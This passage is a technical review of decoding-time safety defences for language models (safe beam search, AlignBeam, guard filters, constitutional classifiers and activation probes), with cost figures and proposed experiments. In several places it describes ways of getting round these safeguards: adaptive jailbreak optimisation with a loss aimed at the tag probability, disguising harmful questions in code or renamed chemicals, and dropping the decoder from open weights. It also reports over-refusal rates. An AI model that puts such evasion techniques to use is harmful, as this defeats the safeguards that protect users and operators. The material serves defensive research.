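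Sam and colleagues do not say whether the optimisation accounted for safe beam search. If it targeted only the model's tendency to comply, the results apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the search, and an attacker who knows about it could succeed more often. The favourable results for SafeProbing have the same limitation, because Zhao and colleagues used existing jailbreaks that were not designed to avoid its warning signal. Chawla and colleagues also left adaptive attacks on AlignBeam to future work.

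#### Testing the combination

Researchers have to attack the complete system to find out what a determined attacker can achieve. Alotaibi and Ahmed did this and compared the result with a prediction based on separate tests of each safeguard. The attacker did better than predicted wherever the comparison was precise enough to tell. The complete system also refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with a predicted 60%.

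Such errors can go in either direction. In a real system, one layer may change the text the next layer reads, which can help or hinder that next layer. A prompt that gets past several safeguards at once may also be much harder to find than a separate prompt for each. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) avoided that difficulty by defeating the stages of a pipeline one after another.

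Combinations of defences look better against attacks that don't adapt to them. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 19 attacks and 15 defences, which check the prompt, rewrite it or check the finished answer. No single defence was best against every attack, but well-chosen combinations made the models substantially safer with little loss of helpfulness. The study left out defences that act during decoding, so it supports combining layers in general but doesn't measure what a decoding method would add.

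Luo and Han also counted an attack as successful if any of a fixed number of attempts succeeded. Plain harmful requests to Vicuna succeeded for 58% of the 100 goals within five attempts and for 98% within 80. For Llama 3, the figures were 16% and 27%. An attacker needs both layers to fail only once, so a conditional failure rate averaged over single attempts understates the risk from someone who keeps trying.

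### When the user controls the decoder

All of this assumes that the decoding method is running. A company that offers a model only through its own service can ensure that, because users have no access to the decoding procedure. The protection can remain even when customers fine-tune the model through the service, as long as the company still generates the answers.

Once a model's weights are public, whoever runs it chooses the decoder. Maini and colleagues released SafeLM openly, so users can run it without safe beam search. Those who use ordinary sampling get only the protection that comes from the model's training. They may have no bad intentions and simply keep the default settings of standard software or prefer a faster method.

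Anyone who downloads an openly released model can run it without the decoding method, and the conditional failure rate is then 100%, however well the method performs in tests. They can leave out a separate guard model too. Training-time safety comes with the weights, although further training can remove much of it. For these models, a decoding method can therefore protect operators who want a safer system and the people who use their services, but it can't stop someone who downloads the model to misuse it.

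## What do these methods cost, and what do deployed systems use?

An operator who controls the decoder will run a safety method only if the service stays useful and affordable. Decoding-time methods can make a model refuse harmless requests, and many of them need far more computation per token than ordinary sampling.

### Harmless requests under safe beam search

Sam and colleagues tested safe beam search on everyday requests from the Alpaca dataset. Besides the usual four categories of compliance and refusal, they counted "shortcircuited" answers, which end when the model produces the harmfulness tag. They suggest replacing these answers with a standard refusal, so a user whose harmless request was shortcircuited would see a refusal.

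Models whose safety measures began earlier in pretraining refused slightly more of these harmless requests, but more of their remaining answers were helpful. Sam and colleagues suspect that early tagging ties the tag more closely to harmful text, so the search removes candidates more precisely. But a more precise tag should also reduce refusals of harmless requests.

The pattern could also arise even if no answer improved. Suppose that 80 of 100 answers are helpful, 15 are unhelpful and 5 are refusals. If 5 of the unhelpful answers become refusals, the helpful share of the answers that aren't refusals rises from 84% (80 of 95) to 89% (80 of 90).

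Under top-k sampling, an earlier start slightly reduced refusals of the same requests, so the extra refusals probably come from the search. If a harmless request contains alarming words, the helpful candidates may have higher tag probabilities than the refusals, and the search would discard the helpful candidates.

Everyday requests seldom contain such words, so Alpaca is an easy test. Maini and colleagues also used harmless requests that sound harmful, which would be a harder test, but they did not report results for safe beam search on them. For safety pretraining alone, they mention a modest loss of helpfulness in their introduction but find none in their results section.

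### AlignBeam against a filter

Chawla and colleagues reported that AlignBeam doubled Llama-3.1-8B's refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, and raised them from 5.6% to 40.0% on XSTest.

The 40% refusal rate on XSTest is hard to interpret. The full set has 450 prompts, 200 of which are harmful and should be refused, so the rate alone doesn't show how many of the 180 refusals were mistakes. A second run with the same listed settings gave a rate of only 24.4%. That is 15.6 points lower, while runs with different random seeds differed by 5.6 points.

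OR-Bench-Hard is a clearer measure because all its prompts are harmless. In a separate series of runs, reducing the anchor's influence by lowering the mixing weight α from 0.50 to 0.10 cut refusals on OR-Bench-Hard only from 20.2% to 17.8%, but it more than halved refusals of plain harmful requests. The choice of anchor mattered more. With Qwen2.5-7B-Base as the main model, AlignBeam refused 41.1% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts with the 7-billion-parameter anchor and 62.8% with the 0.5-billion-parameter one. The smaller anchor also let more harmful answers through.

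The effect on ordinary tasks is less certain. Chawla and colleagues found that accuracy fell by only 0.4 percentage points on both school mathematics and medical questions, but they tested with one candidate answer, no judge and a more permissive prompt for the anchor. Those results don't show how much accuracy falls under the safer default settings. The medical model also scored only 13.1% to begin with, so it had little accuracy to lose.

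The obvious alternative is a filter such as Llama Guard. The table compares the methods on Llama-3.1-8B, and its last two columns show how many harmless requests each method refused.

| Defence | HarmBench, refusals | HarmBench, harmful answers | OR-Bench-Hard, refusals | JailbreakBench harmless set, refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.0% | 50.9% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| Fixed refusal phrase | 82.0% | 8.4% | 23.7% | 29.0% |
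| AlignBeam | 79.6% | 8.4% | 22.3% | 26.0% |
| Llama Guard on the prompt | 98.2% | 1.2% | 34.5% | 38.0% |
| Llama Guard on the answer | 98.2% | 0.6% | 34.6% | 39.0% |

Switching from AlignBeam to the prompt filter would prevent 72 more harmful answers per 1,000 HarmBench requests, but would also cause 122 more refusals per 1,000 OR-Bench-Hard requests. Which balance is better depends on how common harmful requests are and how much worse a harmful answer is than a needless refusal. Chawla and colleagues call AlignBeam's balance substantially better, but many operators would choose the filter for dangerous subjects.

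Going by the refusal rates in the table, the filters let through about two thirds of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard. The paper concludes that the filters block nearly all of these requests, because the judge's accuracy score fell to 2.6% or less. That score can't be measuring how often a model helps, since the undefended base model refused only 11.0% of the requests and still scored 13.6%. This makes the refusal rates more believable.

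### Counting model calls

Safe beam search requires a lot of compute because its look-ahead makes a separate model call for each of the *N* candidate tokens in each of the *k* beams.

| Decoding method | Model calls per token | With *k* = 10 and *N* = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary sampling | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary beam search | *k* | 10 |
| Safe beam search, reusing results | *kN* | 100 |
| Safe beam search, without reuse | *kN* + *k* | 110 |

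One call here means processing one new token, with the results for the earlier text already in memory. Each look-ahead call computes probabilities for the whole vocabulary, not just for the tag, so the search can reuse the calls for the *k* surviving candidates to extend them in the next step. The other *kN* − *k* calls, or 90 in the example, only help decide which candidates to discard. An answer of 256 tokens takes about 25,500 calls, compared with 256 for sampling.

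Maini and colleagues call the look-ahead lightweight, which is fair for a single candidate but not for a hundred. A smaller *N* would require fewer calls (40 per token for *N* = 4), but the candidates would be less likely to include a refusal.

The delay for one user would increase by much less than a hundredfold, because the hardware can process many candidates at once. But a busy service normally uses that capacity to answer several users at the same time, so the extra candidates would still raise its costs.

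Much of this computation is avoidable. Ordinary sampling already computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, including the tag. An operator could therefore read the tag probability of the text so far without extra computation, but only after the latest token is sampled. The system could sample normally and switch to the search when that probability rises. If the search ran for 5% of tokens, the average would be about 6 calls per token instead of 100. The trigger would need to account for the tag probability falling as untagged text accumulates.

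### Measured running times

On Llama-3.1-8B, AlignBeam raised the average time per answer from 3.3 to 16.9 seconds, or about five times as long. With one candidate answer and three mixed tokens, answers take about twice as long as without AlignBeam, and Chawla and colleagues estimate that this version keeps about 80% of the safety gain. In the full version, about 69% of the time goes to the last phase, in which the main model finishes all three candidate answers, so generating fewer candidates saves more time than mixing fewer tokens.

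The second and third answers may not be worth generating. AlignBeam needs them only when it uses a judge, and it refused plain harmful requests just as often without one. The judge mainly helped by lowering refusals on XSTest from 46.4% to 40.0%.

Chawla and colleagues also list the slowdown for other methods:

| Method | Slowdown |
| --- | --- |
| AlignBeam, one answer | about 2 times |
| Fixed refusal phrase | 2.4 to 3.2 times |
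| RAIN (from its own paper) | 3.8 to 4.4 times |
| Llama Guard on the answer | 3.9 to 5.5 times |
| Llama Guard on the prompt | 4.1 to 6.0 times |
| AlignBeam, three answers | 4.6 to 6.6 times |
| Proxy tuning | 4.9 to 5.4 times |

I wouldn't rely much on the ranking. A fixed phrase needs no second model, so a slowdown of 2.4 times or more is probably due to the test software. Llama Guard's figures come from a set-up with three candidate answers, so they overstate the slowdown from checking a single prompt or answer.

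### Variety and waiting time

Because safe beam search involves no randomness, a user who dislikes a poem and presses "regenerate" would get the same poem again. An operator could restore some variety by sampling from the candidates that remain after the safety cut, but attackers could then benefit from repeating a request.

The search also makes it harder to show an answer while the model writes it. Any of the ten beams could end up the most probable, so the system can safely display only the words that all ten share. The user might wait for most of the answer before seeing its first sentence, which would be a long delay compared with CARE's average of 57 tokens.

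### Classifiers that stop an answer

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a different kind of protection for its own systems in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). One classifier checks the prompt, and another reads the answer as the model writes it. Both are language models fine-tuned on synthetic examples, which other models generated from a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content. The paper's requirements include few false alarms, moderate computing costs, fast first tokens and continuous display of the answer.

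The output classifier scores the answer after every token, and the system stops the answer if the score exceeds a threshold. Like a tag probability, the score comes from unfinished text, but the classifier is trained to predict whether the complete answer will be harmful.

The system's test results are also evidence on whether protection during generation adds to safety training. The system refused over 95% of new jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them, so at most about 6% of the attempts that the model wouldn't refuse by itself got past the complete system. The test used both classifiers together, so it doesn't measure the separate effect of the one that monitors the answer. The classifiers increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

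Participants spent an estimated 3,000-plus hours attacking an earlier, stricter version. Anthropic offered them up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly all questions in a domain. Nobody got answers to all ten target questions at half the detail of an unprotected model. One reported jailbreak appeared to succeed, but only because a software fault let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

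### Cheaper monitoring in 2026

Later attackers got around these classifiers by scattering a harmful question across innocent-looking pieces of code, or by telling the model to replace chemical names with harmless words. An output classifier without access to the prompt can't decode such an answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced an "exchange classifier" that evaluates the answer together with the prompt. The paper also found that disguises can make the answer worse. Two attacks of this type cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a hard science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

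Their final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two stages:

1. A linear probe reads the main model's internal activations during generation and scores the exchange.
2. If the score passes a threshold, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, a classifier fine-tuned from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange as well.
3. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, and decides whether to block the answer.

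The probe adds almost no computation because it reuses activations the main model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-weight model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-weight classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues changed the usual training method so that the probe could judge unfinished text. If two answers share a harmless opening and only one later becomes harmful, ordinary training would push the opening's score towards 50%, which could stop many good answers. They instead smooth the scores over 16 tokens and weight each position's training error in proportion to exp(*z*), where *z* is the smoothed score before it is converted to a probability. If *z* is −3 in the harmless opening and +3 in a harmful passage, the opening gets 0.25% of the combined weight. The probe can then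 score the opening as safe with almost no penalty.

The comparison covered four systems, each trained to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A serious breach was an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious breaches | Attack attempts | Refusals of real traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
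| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small, then large exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the first system raised the cost of running the model by about the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured, the last system would raise it by less than 1%. The last system also blocked only one real request in 2,000. That rate isn't comparable to Llama Guard's 34.5% on OR-Bench-Hard, because the classifiers cover a few subjects and most real requests look nothing like a weapons question.

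The evidence for lower cost is much stronger than the evidence for better protection. The final system had one breach in 198,000 attempts. At the breach rate of the two-classifier cascade in the third row, the same number of attempts would lead to 1.7 breaches on average, and to one or none about 48% of the time, assuming independent attempts of equal skill. The final system may be safer, but this result is too weak to establish it.

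On about 7,000 earlier jailbreak exchanges, combining the probe with the external classifier worked better than using either alone, and their scores were less correlated than those of two external classifiers. A signal from the main model can therefore add to that of a separate classifier, although these attackers had not designed their prompts to defeat the probe.

### Do developers steer the choice of tokens?

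The classifiers in Anthropic's two studies can end an answer, but they don't compare candidate tokens or guide the model towards a safer continuation, as safe beam search does. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues listed feeding classifier signals into the model's sampling as future work. They report that OpenAI also uses two stages, in which a fast classifier detects sensitive topics such as biology and a second classifier that uses more compute then examines the content.

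Other developers may use such steering without publishing it. Companies don't disclose every safeguard, and Sharma and colleagues say they left out some details of their safeguards for security reasons.

A plausible reason to prefer stopping answers is that a classifier leaves an answer unchanged unless it flags it, while safe beam search changes how the model writes every answer, including harmless ones. Operators can also set a classifier's threshold to meet a chosen refusal rate, but safe beam search has no such setting. In several of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues adjusted each classifier to flag 0.1% of a set of ordinary conversations.

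## Which experiments would separate the contributions?

An operator deciding whether safe beam search is worth using needs to know how much of the protection comes from the search itself. In the closest published comparison, the attack success rate after benign fine-tuning was 23.0% for safety pretraining alone and 8.3% for safety pretraining with safe beam search. The two setups also differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't show how much the search contributed. A clearer experiment would change one thing at a time, use enough requests to detect the effects, and check that the answers stay useful.

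### What the published comparison mixes

The drop from 23.0% to 8.3% probably involved four changes: tags in pretraining, tags in instruction tuning, beam search in place of sampling, and the removal of risky candidates. Maini and colleagues don't state that the 23.0% model had no tags, and one sentence in their results could describe a single model decoded in two ways. However, their test without tags also gave 23.0%, which suggests that there were two models. Sam and colleagues, all five of whom worked on the original study, also describe two main settings, one that combined every measure, including the tags and the search, and one that used rewriting and refusals without tags. If a single tagged model did produce both results, tagging didn't change between them, but the effects of switching to beam search and discarding risky candidates still can't be separated.

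The base models had no instruction tuning, and so no tagged instruction data, but their attack success rate still fell from 28.8% to 11.6%. A large drop therefore doesn't require tagged instruction data, although this result doesn't separate the effects of the other three changes.

### The arms that would separate them

A factorial experiment tests every combination of several factors. Here, three factors cover all four changes:

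- **Pretraining data:** raw web text, or safety data (rewritten text, refusal dialogues and moral education texts).
- **Tags:** none, in instruction tuning only, or in both pretraining and instruction tuning.
- **Decoder:** top-k sampling, plain beam search, beam search with random discards, safe beam search, or an outside classifier that uses the same amount of computation.

Beam search with random discards works like safe beam search but chooses which half to discard at random. It therefore moves the output away from the model's most likely wording without using any information about harm.

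This gives 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 combinations. The two that pair safe beam search with an untagged model are impossible, so Sam and colleagues excluded the model trained only on safe text from their over-refusal results for safe beam search. The other 28 are feasible, and each comparison below isolates one contribution.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What it isolates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety data against raw web text | Tags and decoder | Rewriting, refusals and moral education |
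| Tags in tuning only against no tags | Data and decoder | Tagged instruction data |
| Tags in both stages against tuning only | Data and decoder | Tags in pretraining |
| Plain beam search against top-k sampling | The model | Searching for probable text |
| Random discards against plain beam search | The model | Losing half of the candidates |
| Safe beam search against random discards | The tagged model | The information in the tag probability |
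| Outside classifier against safe beam search | The tagged model and the computation | Whether the tag is the better use of that computation |

The most important test of safe beam search is to compare it with random discards. Both methods discard the same number of candidates and then keep the most probable of the rest, so only the tag probability can explain a consistent difference between them. The researchers could also reverse the rule and discard the half with the *lowest* tag probabilities. If the tag probability identifies harmful candidates, this should make harmful answers more common.

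The table below shows how the results might divide the 14.7-point fall. The first and last rates are published, and the four between them are invented.

| Safety-pretrained model | Attack success rate | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No tags, top-k sampling | 23.0% | – |
| Tags in instruction tuning | 22.0% | −1.0 |
| Tags in pretraining as well | 20.0% | −2.0 |
| Plain beam search | 14.0% | −6.0 |
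| Random discards | 15.0% | +1.0 |
| Safe beam search | 8.3% | −6.7 |

In this case, the tag probability would account for 6.7 of the 14.7 points, less than half. Plain beam search, which needs no tags, would account for almost as much. With other invented numbers, the tag probability could account for nearly everything. The published results are compatible with both possibilities.

#### Keeping the comparisons clean

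The tagged and untagged models should be trained on the same passages in the same order, with the tags as the only difference. If only the tagged model is trained on the harmful passages, the comparison mixes the effect of the tags with the effect of the harmful text.

The decoders also need a common rule for tags that appear in an answer. If only safe beam search replaced such answers with a standard refusal, some of its apparent benefit would come from the replacement. Either every decoder should make this replacement for tagged models, or every decoder should block the tag from appearing.

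A demanding test would compare safe beam search with ordinary sampling plus a guard model, giving both the same amount of computation. With 10 candidates per beam, safe beam search makes 100 model calls per token, which use 170 billion weights in total. Sampling an answer normally and having a guard model of 8 billion weights read it uses 9.7 billion per token. With the computation needed for one safe beam search, an operator could therefore sample 17 complete answers, check them all and return the one that the guard rates safest. This estimate ignores the computation needed to read the prompt. The guard must also be a different model from the judge that scores the experiment, since otherwise the same model would both select the answers and score them.

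### The nearest thing to a two-by-two table

The published rates after benign fine-tuning come close to filling the four arms:

| | Ordinary decoding | With the tag and safe beam search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard pretraining | 38.8% | about 30%, with the tag added in instruction tuning |
| Safety pretraining | 23.0% | 8.3%, with the tag added in pretraining |

Maini and colleagues don't specify whether the 30% result used safe beam search. If it did, moving to the right-hand column removes 8.8 points without safety pretraining and 14.7 points with it. The difference between those effects, 5.9 points, is called the interaction. A positive interaction would mean that safe beam search helps more when the model has had safety pretraining.

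The apparent size of the interaction depends on the scale. Besides percentage points, we can compare the share of failures that remain, which is 77% (30 / 38.8) without safety pretraining and 36% (8.3 / 23.0) with it. Statisticians often use odds instead, meaning the probability of a harmful answer divided by the probability of a safe one. The odds fall from 0.634 to 0.429 without safety pretraining, a factor of 0.68, and from 0.299 to 0.091 with it, a factor of 0.30.

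The last column of this table shows the expected rate for the fourth arm if the decoder had the same effect on both models. The actual rate was 8.3%.

| Scale | Effect without safety pretraining | Effect with it | Fourth arm if the effects were equal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Points removed | 8.8 | 14.7 | 14.2% |
| Share of failures left | 77% | 36% | 17.8% |
| Factor on the odds of failure | 0.68 | 0.30 | 16.8% |
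| Factor on the share of safe answers | 1.14 | 1.19 | 11.9% |

The direction is the same on all four scales, but the effects look nearly equal on the last one. The share of safe answers rose from 61.2% to 70% without safety pretraining and from 77% to 91.7% with it, which are similar proportional increases.

In other cases, the choice of measure can also reverse the comparison. After instruction tuning and before the mathematics training, safety pretraining alone had an attack success rate of 0.7%, and adding safe beam search reduced it to zero. That effect looks far weaker than an 8.8-point fall when measured in points, but much stronger when measured as the share of failures removed.

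The right scale depends on the decision. An operator weighing the benefit against the computing bill needs the difference in percentage points, which is the number of harmful answers avoided per hundred harmful requests. The share of failures left is closer to the conditional failure rate, which matters for judging how well the two layers complement each other. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results, so that they can't pick whichever one makes the interaction look largest.

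#### Why the table can't settle the question

The interaction is meaningful only if the 30% result used the search. Even then, the rows differ in both the pretraining data and when the model learned the tag, so learning the tag earlier could by itself explain why the search did better in the bottom row.

If early tags make the search work, a developer who wants only that effect could add them to ordinary web text and skip the rest of safety pretraining. If the refusal dialogues make it work, perhaps by putting more refusals among the candidates, tags alone would achieve little.

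Rounding adds more uncertainty, because "about 30%" could mean 28% to 32%, which would put the interaction between 3.9 and 7.9 points.

### How many requests would it take?

Detecting an interaction takes many more requests than detecting that a decoder works at all. The usual formula for the number of independent requests in each arm is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the four arms] / (interaction)²

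Here, *p* is an arm's attack success rate. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding an interaction that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does (80% power). For the four published rates, the values of *p*(1 − *p*) are 0.237, 0.210, 0.177 and 0.076, which sum to 0.70. The result is 7.84 × 0.70 / 0.059², or about 1,600 requests per arm.

| Effect to detect | Size in points | Requests per arm |
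| --- | --- | --- |
| Decoder step with safety pretraining | 14.7 | about 90 |
| Decoder step without it | 8.8 | about 450 |
| Difference between the two | 5.9 | about 1,600 |

Detecting the interaction takes so many requests because it is smaller than either effect and its estimate combines the random error of four arms instead of two. The number also depends strongly on the assumed size of the interaction. An interaction of 3.9 points would take about 3,600 requests per arm, and one of 7.9 points about 900.

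Using the same requests in every arm reduces the number of requests needed. Some requests are hard for every model to refuse, and comparing the arms request by request removes much of that shared variation. If the results of each pair of arms have a correlation of 0.3, about 1,100 requests are enough.

The standard test sets are barely large enough. Chawla and colleagues used 1,289 requests, with 520 from AdvBench, 440 from Sorry-Bench, 229 from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench. That would be enough for the paired design but not for the unpaired one. If some of these requests are variants of each other, the set contains less information than its size suggests.

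#### Repeated answers

Sampling several answers to each request helps less than adding requests, because answers to the same request tend to resemble each other. If their correlation is 0.5, averaging five answers to one request reduces the variance by 40%, whereas averaging over five independent requests would reduce it by 80%. Taking five answers per request in the two arms with ordinary decoding would lower the unpaired requirement from about 1,600 requests to about 1,200. The other two arms use safe beam search, which gives the same answer every time, so repeating a request there adds no information.

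This difference can mislead researchers who count a request as a failure if any of five answers is harmful. At 23.0% per answer, five independent attempts would succeed at least once 73% of the time, while five identical attempts against safe beam search would still succeed 8.3% of the time. The gap would grow from 14.7 to 65 points, although a real attacker who noticed the repetition would rephrase the request. Researchers could give each decoder the same number of distinct tests by writing five paraphrases of each request and using them in every arm.

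### How many training runs?

Testing models on more requests can't correct for chance differences in training. Two pretraining runs with the same data but different random seeds (the numbers that fix the initial weights and the order of the data) can produce models that differ in safety. The published settings for locuslab's released base model list a single seed, 42. Chawla and colleagues repeated their main test with three seeds, and refusals varied by only about 0.7 points, but those seeds affected how models generated answers, not how they were trained.

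Comparisons between decoders on one model are less affected by this problem, because every decoder uses the same weights. The interaction is more affected because it compares the decoder's effect on one pretrained model with its effect on another, and either effect could be unusual for that particular run.

Suppose the decoder's effect varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. With one run of each kind, this variation alone gives the difference between the two effects a standard error of 4.2 points. Detecting a 5.9-point interaction with 80% power requires a total standard error of about 2.1 points, so researchers would need about four runs of each kind, even with unlimited requests. Nobody has published the true standard deviation for these models, so a first experiment should estimate it.

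Pretraining also takes up nearly all the computing time. By Sam and colleagues' figures, one pretraining run takes roughly 200 days on a single H100 processor, about 300 times as long as a fine-tuning run, which takes about 16 hours. Evaluation needs only one smaller processor.

The full design needs only four kinds of pretrained model (raw or safety data, with or without tags), because models that get tags only during tuning can start from the untagged ones. Three seeds of each would take about 2,500 H100-days. The runs could be shorter. Li and colleagues tested their safety verdicts on models of the same size trained on 100 billion tokens, a sixth of the amount here. At that length, all twelve runs would take about as much compute as two full ones, although the tag might be less reliable after less training.

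### Comparing decoders at equal over-refusal

A fair test compares methods at the same rate of over-refusal. To match the rates, researchers can adjust an outside classifier's threshold, and they could vary the share of candidates that safe beam search discards.

Plotting attack success against over-refusal for several settings of each method would show which method does better at each over-refusal rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the search has an attack success rate of 8% and refuses 12% of harmless requests, while a classifier has rates of 11% and 6%. The search has the lower attack success rate at these settings, but if discarding only a quarter of the candidates cuts its over-refusal to 6% and raises its attack success to 14%, the classifier is the better choice for an operator who can accept 6% over-refusal.

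A single combined score is a poor substitute for separate measurements. Chawla and colleagues plot a "net" figure, the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. This treats refusing one more harmful request and avoiding one needless refusal as equally valuable. The figure also doesn't measure whether the answers that comply are helpful.

The harmless requests should include some that sound dangerous. Researchers should also repeat the check after benign fine-tuning, where the published benefit of the search is clearest.

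### Attackers who know the decoder

Sam and colleagues gave each model's attack strings 500 rounds of optimisation, with the aim of making the answer begin with "Sure". That target concerns only compliance. An attacker who knows about safe beam search also has to get the compliant opening past the safety cut, and could minimise

loss = −log P("Sure") + λ × [log τ(compliant opening) − log τ(refusal)]

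where τ is the tag probability after each opening and λ sets the weight of the second part. The first part makes compliance likely, and the second lowers the opening's tag probability relative to that of a refusal.

The comparison with a refusal is essential because the attacker has to make "Sure" score as less risky than the refusal. Suppose the tag probability is 0.040 after "Sure" and 0.004 after the start of a refusal. A string that divides both by ten still leaves "Sure" ten times as risky, so the ranking stays the same.

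Each decoder should be tested against an attack designed for it, with the same number of optimisation steps. For the outside classifier, the attacker would add the classifier's score to the loss. Random discards give the attacker no score to optimise against, but the attacker can still search for strings that make nearly every candidate comply.

### Incoherent text scored as safe

Nonsense can pass as safe, as it did for the base model Llama-3.1-8B in the AlignBeam tests. Chawla and colleagues contrast the model's refusal rate of 16.9% with a "safe" rate of 49.1%, but the first figure covers HarmBench and AdvBench together, while the second covers HarmBench alone. Their full results allow like-for-like comparisons:

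| Requests and judge | Answers with a refusal phrase | Judged safe | Judged safe with AlignBeam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench, HarmBench judge | 15.0% | 49.1% | 91.6% |
| HarmBench and AdvBench, HarmBench judge | 16.9% | 51.7% | 96.7% |
| JailbreakBench, Llama Guard 3 | 30.0% | 11.0% | 79.0% |

On HarmBench, at least 34% of the answers had no refusal phrase but still counted as safe. On JailbreakBench, at least 19% of the answers contained a refusal phrase but counted as unsafe. The list of refusal phrases includes the single words "illegal" and "harmful", so an answer that complies and adds a warning can be counted as a refusal. Llama Guard may also flag garbled text that repeats a dangerous request.

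The apparent benefit of AlignBeam was 42.5 points on HarmBench and 68 points on JailbreakBench. The two benchmarks use different requests as well as different judges, so the judge may not explain the whole gap. Running both judges on the same answers would show how much the choice of judge affects the measured benefit.

The same problem could inflate the benefit of safe beam search if its repeated cuts push a small model towards text it would rarely write. Suppose plain beam search gives 15 harmful and 5 incoherent answers per 100 harmful requests, and safe beam search gives 8 harmful and 12 incoherent ones. The harmful rate measured by the judge would fall from 15% to 8%, but all 7 fewer harmful answers could be due to incoherence. Incoherent answers still wouldn't help an attacker, but if the search also garbles answers to harmless requests, it fails the condition of equal helpfulness.

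To detect this, a judge who doesn't know which decoder produced an answer could sort the answers into four groups: harmful, refusal, harmless but coherent, and incoherent. Researchers should report all four for both harmful and harmless requests, and have people check a sample. Random discards are a useful baseline here too, since they show how much incoherence comes from disturbing the search without any safety signal.

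### Where to start

The easiest experiment needs no training. Anyone with a model pretrained on tagged text could run top-k sampling, plain beam search, random discards and safe beam search on it, and measure harm, over-refusal and coherence for each. This would show whether using the tag probability improves on beam search alone. Outsiders may need the original group's help, because the released models may not have been trained with tags. The group's project page describes the code, data and weights as open, so others could instead train a tagged model.

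The next experiments could fine-tune the released model with the tag added to its instruction data. This would provide the missing combination of safety data and a tag learned late, and would take about 16 H100-hours plus the mathematics training. Comparing safe beam search with random discards on that model would show whether the search can work with a late tag.

The only kind of pretrained model that seems to be missing is one trained on raw web text with tags but without rewritten text, refusal dialogues or moral education. Maini and colleagues used those data measures at all three of their tagging rates. Training one such model, with the same instruction tuning as the others, would give a first indication of what safe beam search depends on. If the search removed about as large a share of failures in this model as in the safety-pretrained one, its success would probably be due to the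 tags. If it removed a much smaller share while the tag still ranked harmful answers above safe ones, the model probably produced too few refusals for the search to choose from.
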